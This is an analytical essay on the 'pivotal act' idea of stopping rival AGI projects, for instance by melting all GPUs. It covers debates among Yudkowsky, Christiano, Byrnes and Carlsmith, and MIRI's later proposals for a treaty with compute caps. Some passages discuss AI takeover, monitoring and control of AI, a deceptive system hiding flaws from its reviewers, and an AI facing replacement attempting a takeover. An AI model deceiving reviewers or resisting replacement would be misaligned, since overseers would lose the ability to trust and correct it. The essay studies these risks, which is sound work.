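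One of his readers offered a better argument. A pivotal act has to defeat the plans of other AI laboratories, and the laboratory that carries it out has defences much like theirs, so an AI able to defeat the others could probably defeat its own operators too. This is persuasive for an AI that makes its own plans to get around people who resist it. It doesn't apply to a tool that people aim, such as a bomb, which doesn't need to be aligned even though it can destroy its owner's building as easily as a rival's.

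Readers have kept proposing weak acts. One suggested using an early AI to find ways to improve the human mind, such as reversing age-related decline, so that better researchers could build a safe AGI before anyone else built any AGI. A list quoted in *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* counts human enhancement as pivotal if the best enhanced people become significantly smarter than anyone else. But new medical treatments usually take many years to develop and test, and Yudkowsky expected rivals to catch up within two years.

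*Is this a weak pivotal act* proposes nanobots that destroy only evil AGIs. A reply explains that a weak act is supposed to be safe because the AI is weak, but an AI that can design nanobots and recognise evil AGIs is not. A post on the forum LessWrong asks whether a project could use a safe AI to gain power by ordinary means and then pay for the act. That would avoid the need for a brilliant plan. But money alone would not persuade every state and company to give up its GPUs, and a project rich enough to force them would look to governments much like one with a superweapon.

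*Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* rejects the first step of Yudkowsky's argument instead, and suggests that much less advanced technology might be enough to disable GPUs. Nobody has shown that it would be, and using it would raise the same problems of enforcement and retaliation as using nanomachines.

### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano replied later in June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of the list. He thought that AI could well take over abruptly, that society might become unrecognisable within months of AI's first large effects, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very hard to achieve. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AIs could lower the danger in several ways at once. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy"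 (easy opportunities, such as unclaimed profits) that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent, and Christiano's approach produces six separate measures that each remove 30 percent of the remaining risk. The risk falls to about 7 percent, although no single measure is decisive. Yudkowsky worries that the measures would all fail together, because one reckless project might ignore every one of them. If there is a 20 percent chance that all six fail for a shared reason like this, the risk is almost 18 percent, which is much lower than 60 percent but still dangerous.

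Christiano expected AIs to become useful for alignment well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He did not expect an AI that can invent nanotechnology to appear in a world otherwise like today's, because somewhat weaker AIs would already have transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways".

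Yudkowsky had argued in point 11 that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, so the AI has to go far beyond anything it practised in training. Christiano answered that early systems would probably learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in big collaborative projects, with many people involved at first. The GPU example fits this approach poorly because the last step, releasing the machines, can't be rehearsed at full scale. Alignment research is much easier to divide into small tasks.

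They also disagreed about whether people could check an AI's work. In point 30 Yudkowsky wrote that people cannot check any output powerful enough to save the world before using it, and he called an output that they could check another form of weak act. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding it. Mathematics supports his view, since a computer can check every step of a proof that took great skill to find. But it can do this only because mathematicians have stated exactly what the proof has to establish. No such statement exists for an aligned AI, and a deceptive system would put flaws where its reviewers were least likely to look.

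Christiano's strongest objection was political. An AI laboratory with enough power to take away everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how forcefully they would respond. In his view, preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence that governments won't act. He gave even an unusual political success a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival overall.

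The ban on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, gives some support to Christiano's hope that demonstrations can move governments. Chemists warned about the gases in 1974, researchers reported the ozone hole in 1985, and states signed the Montreal Protocol about two years later, in 1987. One of Yudkowsky's readers cited the ban as a sign of how slow governments are, saying that agreement came 13 years after the discovery of the hole, but the 13 years run from the chemists' warning. The support is limited because diplomats had started work before the hole appeared, and CFCs were far easier to replace than AGI would be.

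*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, gives the views of eight members of the team. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the points they disagreed with most. They thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but not through one discrete action by a small group. They were divided over whether narrow AI could be enough and whether weak pivotal acts exist. Several accepted point 7 only for an act that is sudden and decisive, or that prevents every other AGI from ever existing. One thought there might be engineering solutions that don't need AI with broad abilities.

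The eight specialists listed questions behind their disagreements, including how powerful a system has to be to save the world (*r*). They had no agreed value for *r*.

### Could an aligned AI protect everyone else?

If aligned AIs could reliably defend the world against unaligned ones, nobody would need to stop the unaligned ones from being built. In October 2022, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety, analysed what such a defence would take. He had already raised the main difficulties in a June discussion of Yudkowsky's list. He thought that even a more capable aligned AI would need aggressive measures, far outside accepted politics, to protect people from an AGI trying to kill everyone. He also expected that, within years of the first dangerous AGI, very many actors would have enough computing power to build one.

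Byrnes imagined that DeepMind builds an aligned AI a year before Meta builds a dangerous one. DeepMind might use its AI to read papers on cancer and suggest treatments, which would not stop Meta. Or it might ask the AI what to do next. An honest AI could answer that DeepMind should let it improve itself, think of every way to destroy the world, and then devise defences. Byrnes suspected that people careful enough to build an aligned AI would also refuse to do this.

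The researcher Carl Shulman answered that an aligned AI with a head start could go through its own intelligence explosion and build up industry in space without violating any state's territory. It would soon have the technology and military hardware to block attacks, and could persuade or trade with other AGI developers. This plan would not require attacking anyone's GPUs, but a company would have to let its AI become overwhelmingly powerful, which rival states might find just as alarming.

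Another reader suggested giving every other developer a safe design. Byrnes asked what would happen if eleven developers accepted it and the twelfth preferred its own ideas. If each developer independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them do is about 54 percent for twelve developers and less than 1 percent for a hundred, so the plan depends heavily on how many developers there are. Byrnes guessed that some single GPUs could already perform about as many operations per second as a human-level AGI needs. Shulman noted that the A100, a leading GPU at the time, had only 80 gigabytes of memory, probably far too little to match its speed.

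The reader also proposed that aligned AIs watch for dangerous projects and warn the authorities. Byrnes replied that some governments would ignore the warnings, and that a thorough search might require hacking into every data centre on Earth, including secret military ones. Defending power grids and weapons systems would require complete access from their owners, who might hesitate for too long to give it to an AI. He added that scientists had designed a working COVID-19 vaccine almost at once, yet societies were slow to benefit from it.

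These obstacles are mostly about permission and trust, so a more intelligent AI would not remove them. But a defence might still succeed. As the other reader pointed out, a country might protect itself without every other country's cooperation, and the discovery of a weapon able to kill everyone could quickly change what the public accepts. Byrnes was more confident that people needed to find out whether a pivotal act was necessary than that it was necessary.

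### Using AI while it is still safe enough

Later proposals have mostly followed Christiano in looking for many improvements. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, safe AIs help people align the next systems, measure their risks and restrain their development. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot yet overpower humanity. He calls the result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

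The sweet spot doesn't directly contradict point 7, because Carlsmith doesn't require the AI to be harmless by itself. Good computer security and close monitoring can stop a takeover by an AI that would succeed against a careless company. But the sweet spot may not last long. For example, developers might be able to handle AIs up to 70 on the scale from 0 to 100, while their best AI is at 60. If AI labour raises the safe limit by 5 points a month and capability by 8, the best AI passes the limit after a little more than three months. To stay in the sweet spot, the developers would have to slow down or move labour from capability to safety.

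As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders think AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until people with enhanced intelligence make radical progress on alignment, which would require a long pause. Carlsmith thinks it is foolish to give up on AI labour now, but he admits that people are right to distrust anyone who promises to race to the brink and brake at the last moment.

Whether safety can be achieved in stages depends largely on how quickly AI improves. A comment on *Boundaries, Part 2* quotes Eli Tyre, who observed that people could gain a little more time or safety at each stage, but that a very fast takeoff would call for severe interventions. A slower takeoff also gives more warning. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI facing replacement might attempt a takeover even with poor odds, so people may see failed attempts by AIs no stronger than humans.

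*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* draws a darker conclusion from a slow takeoff. Rivals would be so close behind that stopping them would be risky or bloody. If nobody stopped them, AGIs that follow human orders would spread until someone attacked, and whoever attacked first would probably win. On this view, alignment research alone is not enough, however much AI labour goes into it, because the remaining danger comes from the people giving the orders.

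Few researchers work directly on the dilemma in point 7. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists one research agenda that addresses the problem that pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities, compared with six on corrigibility and 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values. AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety when it matters most, but none had committed to a particular share of that labour, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in its introduction to an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra recorded in October 2025.

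## How readers took the example, and its effect on reputations

The GPU example could work as a test only if readers understood it as Yudkowsky did, and many did not. Some thought that MIRI planned to melt the world's GPUs. Others thought he meant a single burst of destruction, or the least that anyone would have to do. His wording encouraged all these mistakes.

Readers who believed Yudkowsky planned to melt GPUs were wrong, since he said from the start that he did not intend to. But in the same message he mentioned "the actual thing I have in mind", which does sound like a plan. A reader of *AGI Ruin* later summed up the plan of "Yudkowsky and others" as somehow taking over the world and preventing anybody else from building AI. That summary is harsher than anything Yudkowsky wrote, though he did want some AI project to gain the power to stop all the others.

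Some readers took "melt all GPUs" literally and expected one burst of destruction. Yudkowsky explained the need for a lasting ban only in replies to questions, and most people who heard the phrase never saw those replies. One reader of *AGI Ruin* therefore objected that the act was too weak, and added that the public would call it terrorism and that AI safety would become taboo.

A defender answered by quoting a fuller version from one of Yudkowsky's comments. In that version, the project burns all GPUs in clusters of more than four, prevents anyone from building new clusters, and withstands the reaction of governments and interest groups. Even his careful versions differed, since in November 2021 he had set the limit at one networked GPU.

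The defender imagined Iceland carrying out the act. Iceland would have to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project and go on destroying GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next. The attempt would fail if someone bombed the servers or kidnapped the researchers. To prevent this, the AGI could help move itself and the team to the Moon, with supplies for ten years or more, before melting any GPUs on Earth.

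Yudkowsky wanted a limited AI to avoid understanding people, so the critic asked how it could fend off commandos and missiles. The defender replied that distance would protect the team, though going as far as the Moon was probably overkill, and thought it plausible that the whole world would give in for ten years or so. By the end the critic thought the act was "very badly described as merely 'melt the gpus'" and much crazier than it had first sounded. That complaint is fair, because the phrase leaves out the lasting ban and the defence against governments.

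Yudkowsky called the example an overestimate of the power needed, so by his account it isn't the smallest act that would suffice. Yet he kept using it to represent what somebody would have to do, and one reader asked whether it only indicated a scale or was also a possible solution. Another asked whether a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could achieve much the same thing through an electromagnetic pulse. Someone replied that a pulse mainly threatens equipment attached to long wires, such as power grids, and would almost certainly spare other electronics.

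The question about nuclear explosions treats destroying GPUs as the goal, whereas Yudkowsky was using it to measure what an AI can do. People have continued to look for literal ways to do it. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Pivotal Acts*, lists a 2024 question about bacteria that decompose metal and a 2025 post that offers "a better version" of the pivotal act.

### Stretching the word "pivotal"

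Some readers used the term "pivotal act" without keeping to its definition. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, complained about this in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* on 7 June 2022, two days after *AGI Ruin* appeared. He had begun to hear the term only in 2020, about five years after Arbital defined it, and its use grew rapidly once MIRI published the 2021 debates. He thought most people had picked up the meaning from context. They were now applying it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades.

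One reader pointed out that a delay can still be half of a pivotal act, even though it only postpones the danger. Six years is enough if somebody has a second plan that will secure a good future provided humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Arnold replied that the people he had in mind had no second plan, and that when he raised this with them in person, they seemed to realise for the first time that they needed one. Another reader usually imagined an act that would delay AGI by ten years to leave time to solve alignment, compared with the lead of about six months that this reader thought OpenAI had.

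A critic in the same discussion wanted to abandon the term. The critic argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection that keep a fault from spreading, even though heroic firefighters might occasionally save one. Arnold did not necessarily disagree, but he thought that people who reject the concept should stop using the word rather than loosen its definition. He also valued the strict definition because it helps people notice that many vaguely helpful plans would not end the acute risk period, even if people carried out all of them together.

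The definition itself put off at least one reader, who took Arnold's advice to read the Arbital entry and gave up partway through. The entry called loose use of the term a discourtesy, introduced several near-synonyms and abandoned terms in quick succession, and attributed the vocabulary to "AI alignment researchers", who the reader suspected were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader decided to keep using "pivotal act" as other people did. Arnold thought this was an overreaction, since the term existed only because Yudkowsky wanted a name for a particular idea. Another participant suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less guarding.

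Johannes Mayer published another correction after Arnold's, *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, on 5 November 2023. In LessWrong's index, the first Ngo debate has 261 points from readers' votes, Arnold's post has 128 and Mayer's has 41. Votes reflect approval as well as readership, so these scores are only weak evidence that the corrections reached fewer people than the example did.

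### Whether the denial reassured anyone

Yudkowsky expected his denial to calm people who found the example outrageous. One reader doubted that it had ever reassured "a single concerned person". This reader wrote that burning all the GPUs would be an act of war, and that telling people you are only advocating something similarly extreme hardly helps.

Another reader answered that the denial was reassuring. In policy debates, people tend to judge a statement by what it seems to imply as well as by its literal meaning. Discussing an act he did not want made it clearer that Yudkowsky was talking about theory rather than campaigning.

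Because Yudkowsky used melting GPUs as a stand-in for a plan he didn't name, nobody can honestly quote him as recommending that anyone do it. But this doesn't reassure people who object to any small group overriding everyone else.

He also chose an odd reason for ruling the example out. In November 2021 he wrote that if any "children" became indignant, he could give them the "child-reassuring reasons" why nobody would melt GPUs in real life. Calling them children cannot have helped, and the only reason he gave was that the act would be too hard to align, so people who thought it would be wrong didn't learn whether he agreed.

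Other people evidently doubted that his denial was enough. During the discussion about Iceland, the critic twice reminded readers that neither side was proposing the act, explaining that someone might otherwise take lines out of context.

### The "supervillain" complaint

Another reader of *AGI Ruin* thought the example was harmful even as a hypothetical. Yudkowsky had repeated it so often, the reader argued, that a project might try it with an AGI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough to avoid catastrophic damage. The reader also thought the example would encourage racing, as Critch had warned, and that it made the AI safety community look "thoroughly supervillain-y". This reader wanted companies to spend some years building only AGIs that probably do not seek power, while governments monitored computing power to stop anyone more reckless.

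One reply compared pivotal acts to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear strategy in which each side deters the other by being able to destroy it in return. That strategy also sounded extreme, and states adopted it because nuclear weapons had changed the situation. The comparison is a good reason to discuss extreme strategies openly, but it does less to defend a pivotal act. Deterrence depends on each side knowing what will provoke the other, whereas a project that melted everyone's GPUs would probably have to take the owners by surprise.

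Other replies probably made the impression worse, especially for readers who feared an unchallengeable ruler. One person thought that surviving the arrival of AGI was worth losing some GPUs, and described themselves as normally a hardline libertarian who would go "full Orwellian" on this subject. When someone else warned of permanent totalitarianism, the answer was that a powerful AGI would not need prisons or executions, because it could enforce its ban so efficiently that trying to build a rival would be "like trying to fight gravity".

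Another critic stated the political objection more exactly, arguing that forbidding people to build AGI restricts their freedom, and that whether to do so can be settled by a society through broad consent or by a minority through force. To this critic, "pivotal act" is just "a nice name" for settling it by force, and the technology only hides that somebody has made a political choice. Yudkowsky could accept that description and reply that the alternative is extinction.

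No project is known to have tried to melt all GPUs, though some people fear one will, and nobody has the nanomachines to do it. A misguided team is more likely to try something milder, such as hacking a rival, which takes much less ability.

### The TIME article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

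It is easy to confuse this proposal with the GPU example, because the same man described both and both involve destroying AI hardware. They differ in almost every other way:

| | GPU example | TIME article |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One project with an aligned AGI | An alliance of states |
| Means | Self-copying nanomachines | Tracking of GPU sales, with airstrikes as a last resort |
| Target | All GPUs | Large clusters that violate the ban |
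| Can owners avoid the attack? | No | Yes, by obeying the ban |
| Did Yudkowsky recommend it? | No | Yes |

A forum user who supported the article worried that people would hear that Yudkowsky wanted someone to bomb data centres unilaterally, although he had asked for an international coalition to enforce a treaty. The user pointed out that simple messages spread faster than complicated ones.

The press simplified Yudkowsky's position. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He had not proposed this, but he had written that states should treat preventing extinction by AI as a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they should accept some risk of such an exchange. The headline is close to that view. Vice also argued that an airstrike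 on an American or Chinese data centre would start a war, which is a serious objection to his actual proposal.

Many people who knew Yudkowsky's work were also unhappy. One forum user wrote that he had called for nuclear strikes, then reread the article and withdrew the claim, but still said the article was what made them start to worry about his judgement and public statements. Another said that it was "entirely deranged" to risk a nuclear war by attacking a country that had never signed the agreement, whichever side fired the first nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky did not dispute that most agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the states that sign them. His proposal goes further than an ordinary treaty because it would also be enforced against states that had not signed.

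The reaction also depended on where readers lived. One commentary on the article used the bombing of a Russian data centre as its example. A reader from outside the United States said this looked like Western bias and distracted from the main question. A Russian who intended to translate the commentary decided to replace "Russian" with "other country's" because it felt safer.

A reporter asked about the article at a White House press briefing. No one has documented as much attention to the GPU example. The charge that people worried about AI advocate violence predates the article. In February 2023, the month before it appeared, Yudkowsky complained of a campaign to "FAKE the story" that they do.

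Yudkowsky addressed the charge again three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he accuses some opponents of inventing quotations in which he calls for bombing or nuking data centres. He distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from violence that may come from anyone at any time. People know, for example, that the state will not shoot them if they pay their taxes. Some readers of the TIME article had insisted that a legal airstrike is still violence. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but he thinks ordinary people are right to care whether force is lawful.

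Yudkowsky gives two reasons for rejecting unlawful violence against AI companies, and they apply very differently to the GPU example. One is that it would not work. He writes that if someone shut down 5 percent of AI research, everybody would still die, only slightly later, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries. This reason doesn't rule out melting every GPU and keeping them melted, an example he chose because it would work everywhere at once.

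His other reason is that people cannot predict or avoid violence from an endless list of possible sources, and are right to be frightened of it. This applies fully to the GPU example, because a hospital or film studio that owned GPUs could not have known that a private project was about to destroy them, and had no rule it could obey to prevent this. By the standard he set out in 2026, melting the GPUs would be unlawful force even if it saved everyone.

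### Buterin's objection about trust

The best-known critic of pivotal acts outside AI research is probably Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain. In November 2023 he published the essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The forum post *E/acc and the political compass of AI war* quotes the passage in which Buterin describes a pivotal act as a single act by an AI that leaves humans in charge of a world where defence is easier. The passage discusses the general idea and does not mention GPUs.

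Buterin thought too many plans to save the world involved giving a small group extreme power and hoping they would use it wisely. His main practical objection was that people do not trust anyone to hold such power. He had run nine small Twitter polls, each asking whether people would rather delay AI by ten years for everyone or let a particular company, government or international body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

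The result is unlikely to be luck. If opinion had been evenly divided and the polls independent, the chance of all nine favouring delay would have been 1 in 512. The larger weakness is that the respondents were Twitter users who chose to take part, so the result may not hold for the public.

The choice he offered also fits the GPU example awkwardly. His respondents preferred delaying AI for everyone and distrusted giving one group overwhelming power. Melting the GPUs would achieve the delay by giving one group that power, and the polls don't show what respondents would have chosen if that were the only way to get it.

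Despite his objection, Buterin shares much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He thinks somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group working on individual GPUs. Yudkowsky made much the same argument in point 4 of *AGI Ruin*. Buterin wants to avoid both a world government and a pivotal act, so he favours technologies that strengthen defence and spread power widely. He also favours closer cooperation between people and computers, starting with brain-computer interfaces. One reader of the forum post doubted that people linked to computers in this way could compete with machines unless AI development was also slowed a great deal. If that reader is right, Buterin's alternative would need some version of the delay that pivotal acts were supposed to provide.

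### Evidence of harm

Direct references to the GPU example outside AI safety forums are hard to find, so there is little evidence that it damaged anyone's reputation with the wider public. Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review*, presented the Ngo debate to his blog's readers as an argument about whether "tool AIs" built for particular tasks would be safer than AIs that pursue goals. That was the debate's main subject, which the example had only served to introduce.

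Critics had many other complaints by the time Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objected to the book's "draconian chip monitoring proposals", which involve state supervision. Transformer's *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky's warnings had helped start the race he feared. He introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and Greg Brockman read his work avidly before co-founding OpenAI. This charge about his actual influence on AI companies is better supported than the claim that a hypothetical attack on GPUs encouraged them to race.

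Another reviewer blamed MIRI's earlier rhetoric about deceptive goal-seekers forming inside neural networks for contributing to an "alignment winter", a loss of interest in research on making AI safe. The reviewer considered this rhetoric almost impossible to disprove. The reviewer also blamed Donald Trump's return to the White House, which had ended Anthropic's influence there, and a widespread feeling that researchers had mostly solved alignment. The reviewer did not list the GPU example as a cause, and offered no way to tell how much each cause had contributed.

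The example could still plausibly have harmed people who never used it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no single unifying text but does have a central figure, Yudkowsky. Outsiders who share that view may hold his most alarming remarks against researchers who reject those remarks, such as Christiano and Critch. Measuring the effect would require a survey asking policymakers or the public whether they have heard of the example and whether it changed their opinion of the field, and no such survey has come to light.

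## From one project's act to agreements between states, 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky kept arguing that somebody had to carry out a pivotal act even after he had largely stopped expecting anyone to succeed. On 1 April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but Yudkowsky began it by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". He and Soares endorsed a commenter's explanation that only the title and one of the answers in the post were jokes.

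Yudkowsky still wanted people to improve humanity's chances. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his advice as maximising the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent roughly doubles the odds, so on this measure it is worth about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent. Neither improvement counts towards a pivotal act under Arbital's definition. The critic who wrote the summary thought the talk of dying was demotivating even for people who accepted the measure.

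### Why MIRI turned to governments

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that because an international ban had seemed so difficult, it had until recently put much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", a category that includes pivotal acts.

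MIRI gave two reasons for changing course. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. Second, the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader first asked the guests how likely they thought doom was.

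MIRI still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it was more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research internationally.

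In 2022 Wentworth had demanded that Critch compare unilateral and multilateral routes. MIRI now made that comparison and ranked them in the opposite order from Wentworth, but it published no probabilities for either. No government had banned gain-of-function research, which was the test Yudkowsky had set Critch, so MIRI based its new hope on how people were talking about AI rather than on any existing ban.

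MIRI's goal had not changed. It wrote that humanity might take on a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", and a pivotal act was also supposed to end that period. As a fallback, MIRI proposed that governments not ready to stop AI development build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

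In a September 2023 debate about pausing AI, one participant whose views were close to Yudkowsky's broke more openly with the old plan. The participant argued that even if the most responsible company built AGI first and avoided destroying the world, it might be unable to use the AGI safely to stop anyone else, in which case it would have helped no more than by shutting down. If that is right, a careful project gains little from being in the lead, though MIRI's 2017 strategy had depended on such a lead.

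Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. One reader of the update argued that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Similarly, physicists spent decades searching for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. A defender of MIRI's position admitted they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment could be solved in time.

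### Eight GPUs or sixteen

Others were already drafting treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2025 MIRI produced two detailed proposals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares described one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is a draft treaty by MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

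Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's website, they argue that setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, while setting it too high would kill everyone. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since nine of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost at least $270,000.

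Scher and colleagues set the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s, though they call their numbers guesses. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of an earlier treaty draft on the book's website, sets the same limit. This is looser than Yudkowsky's condition of November 2021 that nobody could build a new system with more than one networked GPU. The table shows how long each system would take to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for training a new model. The times are for H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic.

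| Proposal | Largest system allowed without monitoring | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPU example, November 2021 | 1 GPU | 32 years |
| GPU example, the fuller version | 4 GPUs | 8 years |
| Book, 2025 | 8 GPUs | 4 years |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | 16 GPUs | 2 years |

More importantly, the machines in the GPU example would destroy any system above the limit, while the draft agreement would let owners keep larger systems in facilities that inspectors monitor and continue running existing AI models there. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Some models of the time took more computation to train than the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling would allow, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

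The draft also avoids a weakness of the 2021 condition, because it measures computing power and memory rather than counting chips. The limit would stay equivalent to 16 H100s even if Nvidia made a chip ten times as fast. Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, to give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

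They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are skilled enough to do this research, and they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. The nanomachines in the GPU example could not have enforced this ban.

Finding the chips would be the hardest part of enforcing the limit. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is well below the sizes they are confident states could detect, so they rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians to find the smaller ones.

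Scher and colleagues also considered a measure much closer to melting every GPU, in which states would dismantle the existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but might need very little time if the chips were still in place. They nevertheless chose to keep the chips, because people could go on benefiting from existing AI and governments would be more likely to agree.

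### Force with rules

States would enforce the agreement first with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, countries that did not join would lose the right to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would allow "protective actions", including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

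They attach conditions that the GPU example lacked. A state would need credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

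These rules answer much of the objection that nobody could predict or avoid the melting of their GPUs. They work less well between the two strongest members, the United States and China. At first, these two would be the only members of the council that runs the agreement. The council could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block one at its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and, in the end, on a threat to attack the other. Under the draft, members would also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another country bombs its data centres.

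Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* that governments would want to comply once they understood that building superintelligence is suicide. They think critics imagine a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A leader who saw those odds might well take the gamble, so the argument depends on persuading leaders that disaster is nearly certain, which many AI researchers don't believe. For leaders who remain unconvinced, Yudkowsky and Soares propose military force, citing the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

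States have sometimes enforced such limits on nuclear weapons, with mixed results. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread, and they think even one failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable. One critic of the book concluded that no treaty could do what Yudkowsky and Soares ask, and that only something like a world government with the power to ban AI would be enough to meet the threat they describe.

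Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, singled out the book's eight-GPU limit, ban on research and plan to destroy rogue data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. The GPU example has the same problem of concentrated power, since it begins with one project in sole control of an extremely powerful AI.

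### What to do with the time

A ban only postpones the danger unless people use the time to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years, roughly the time since the first atomic bomb, might well be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt may have to last decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include alignment research that has solved problems reliably for years, broad expert agreement that its methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

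According to MIRI's strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first make people smarter, for instance by simulating human brains on computers, and let those people work on alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they call this the most promising of several options and urge humanity to pursue others too. They expect modestly enhanced people to remain much easier to understand than an AI, because their brains and emotions would be essentially like everyone else's.

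MIRI added the practical reason that regulators may find it very hard to tell when an AI is safe enough to build, but could more easily judge whether an attempt to enhance people had worked.

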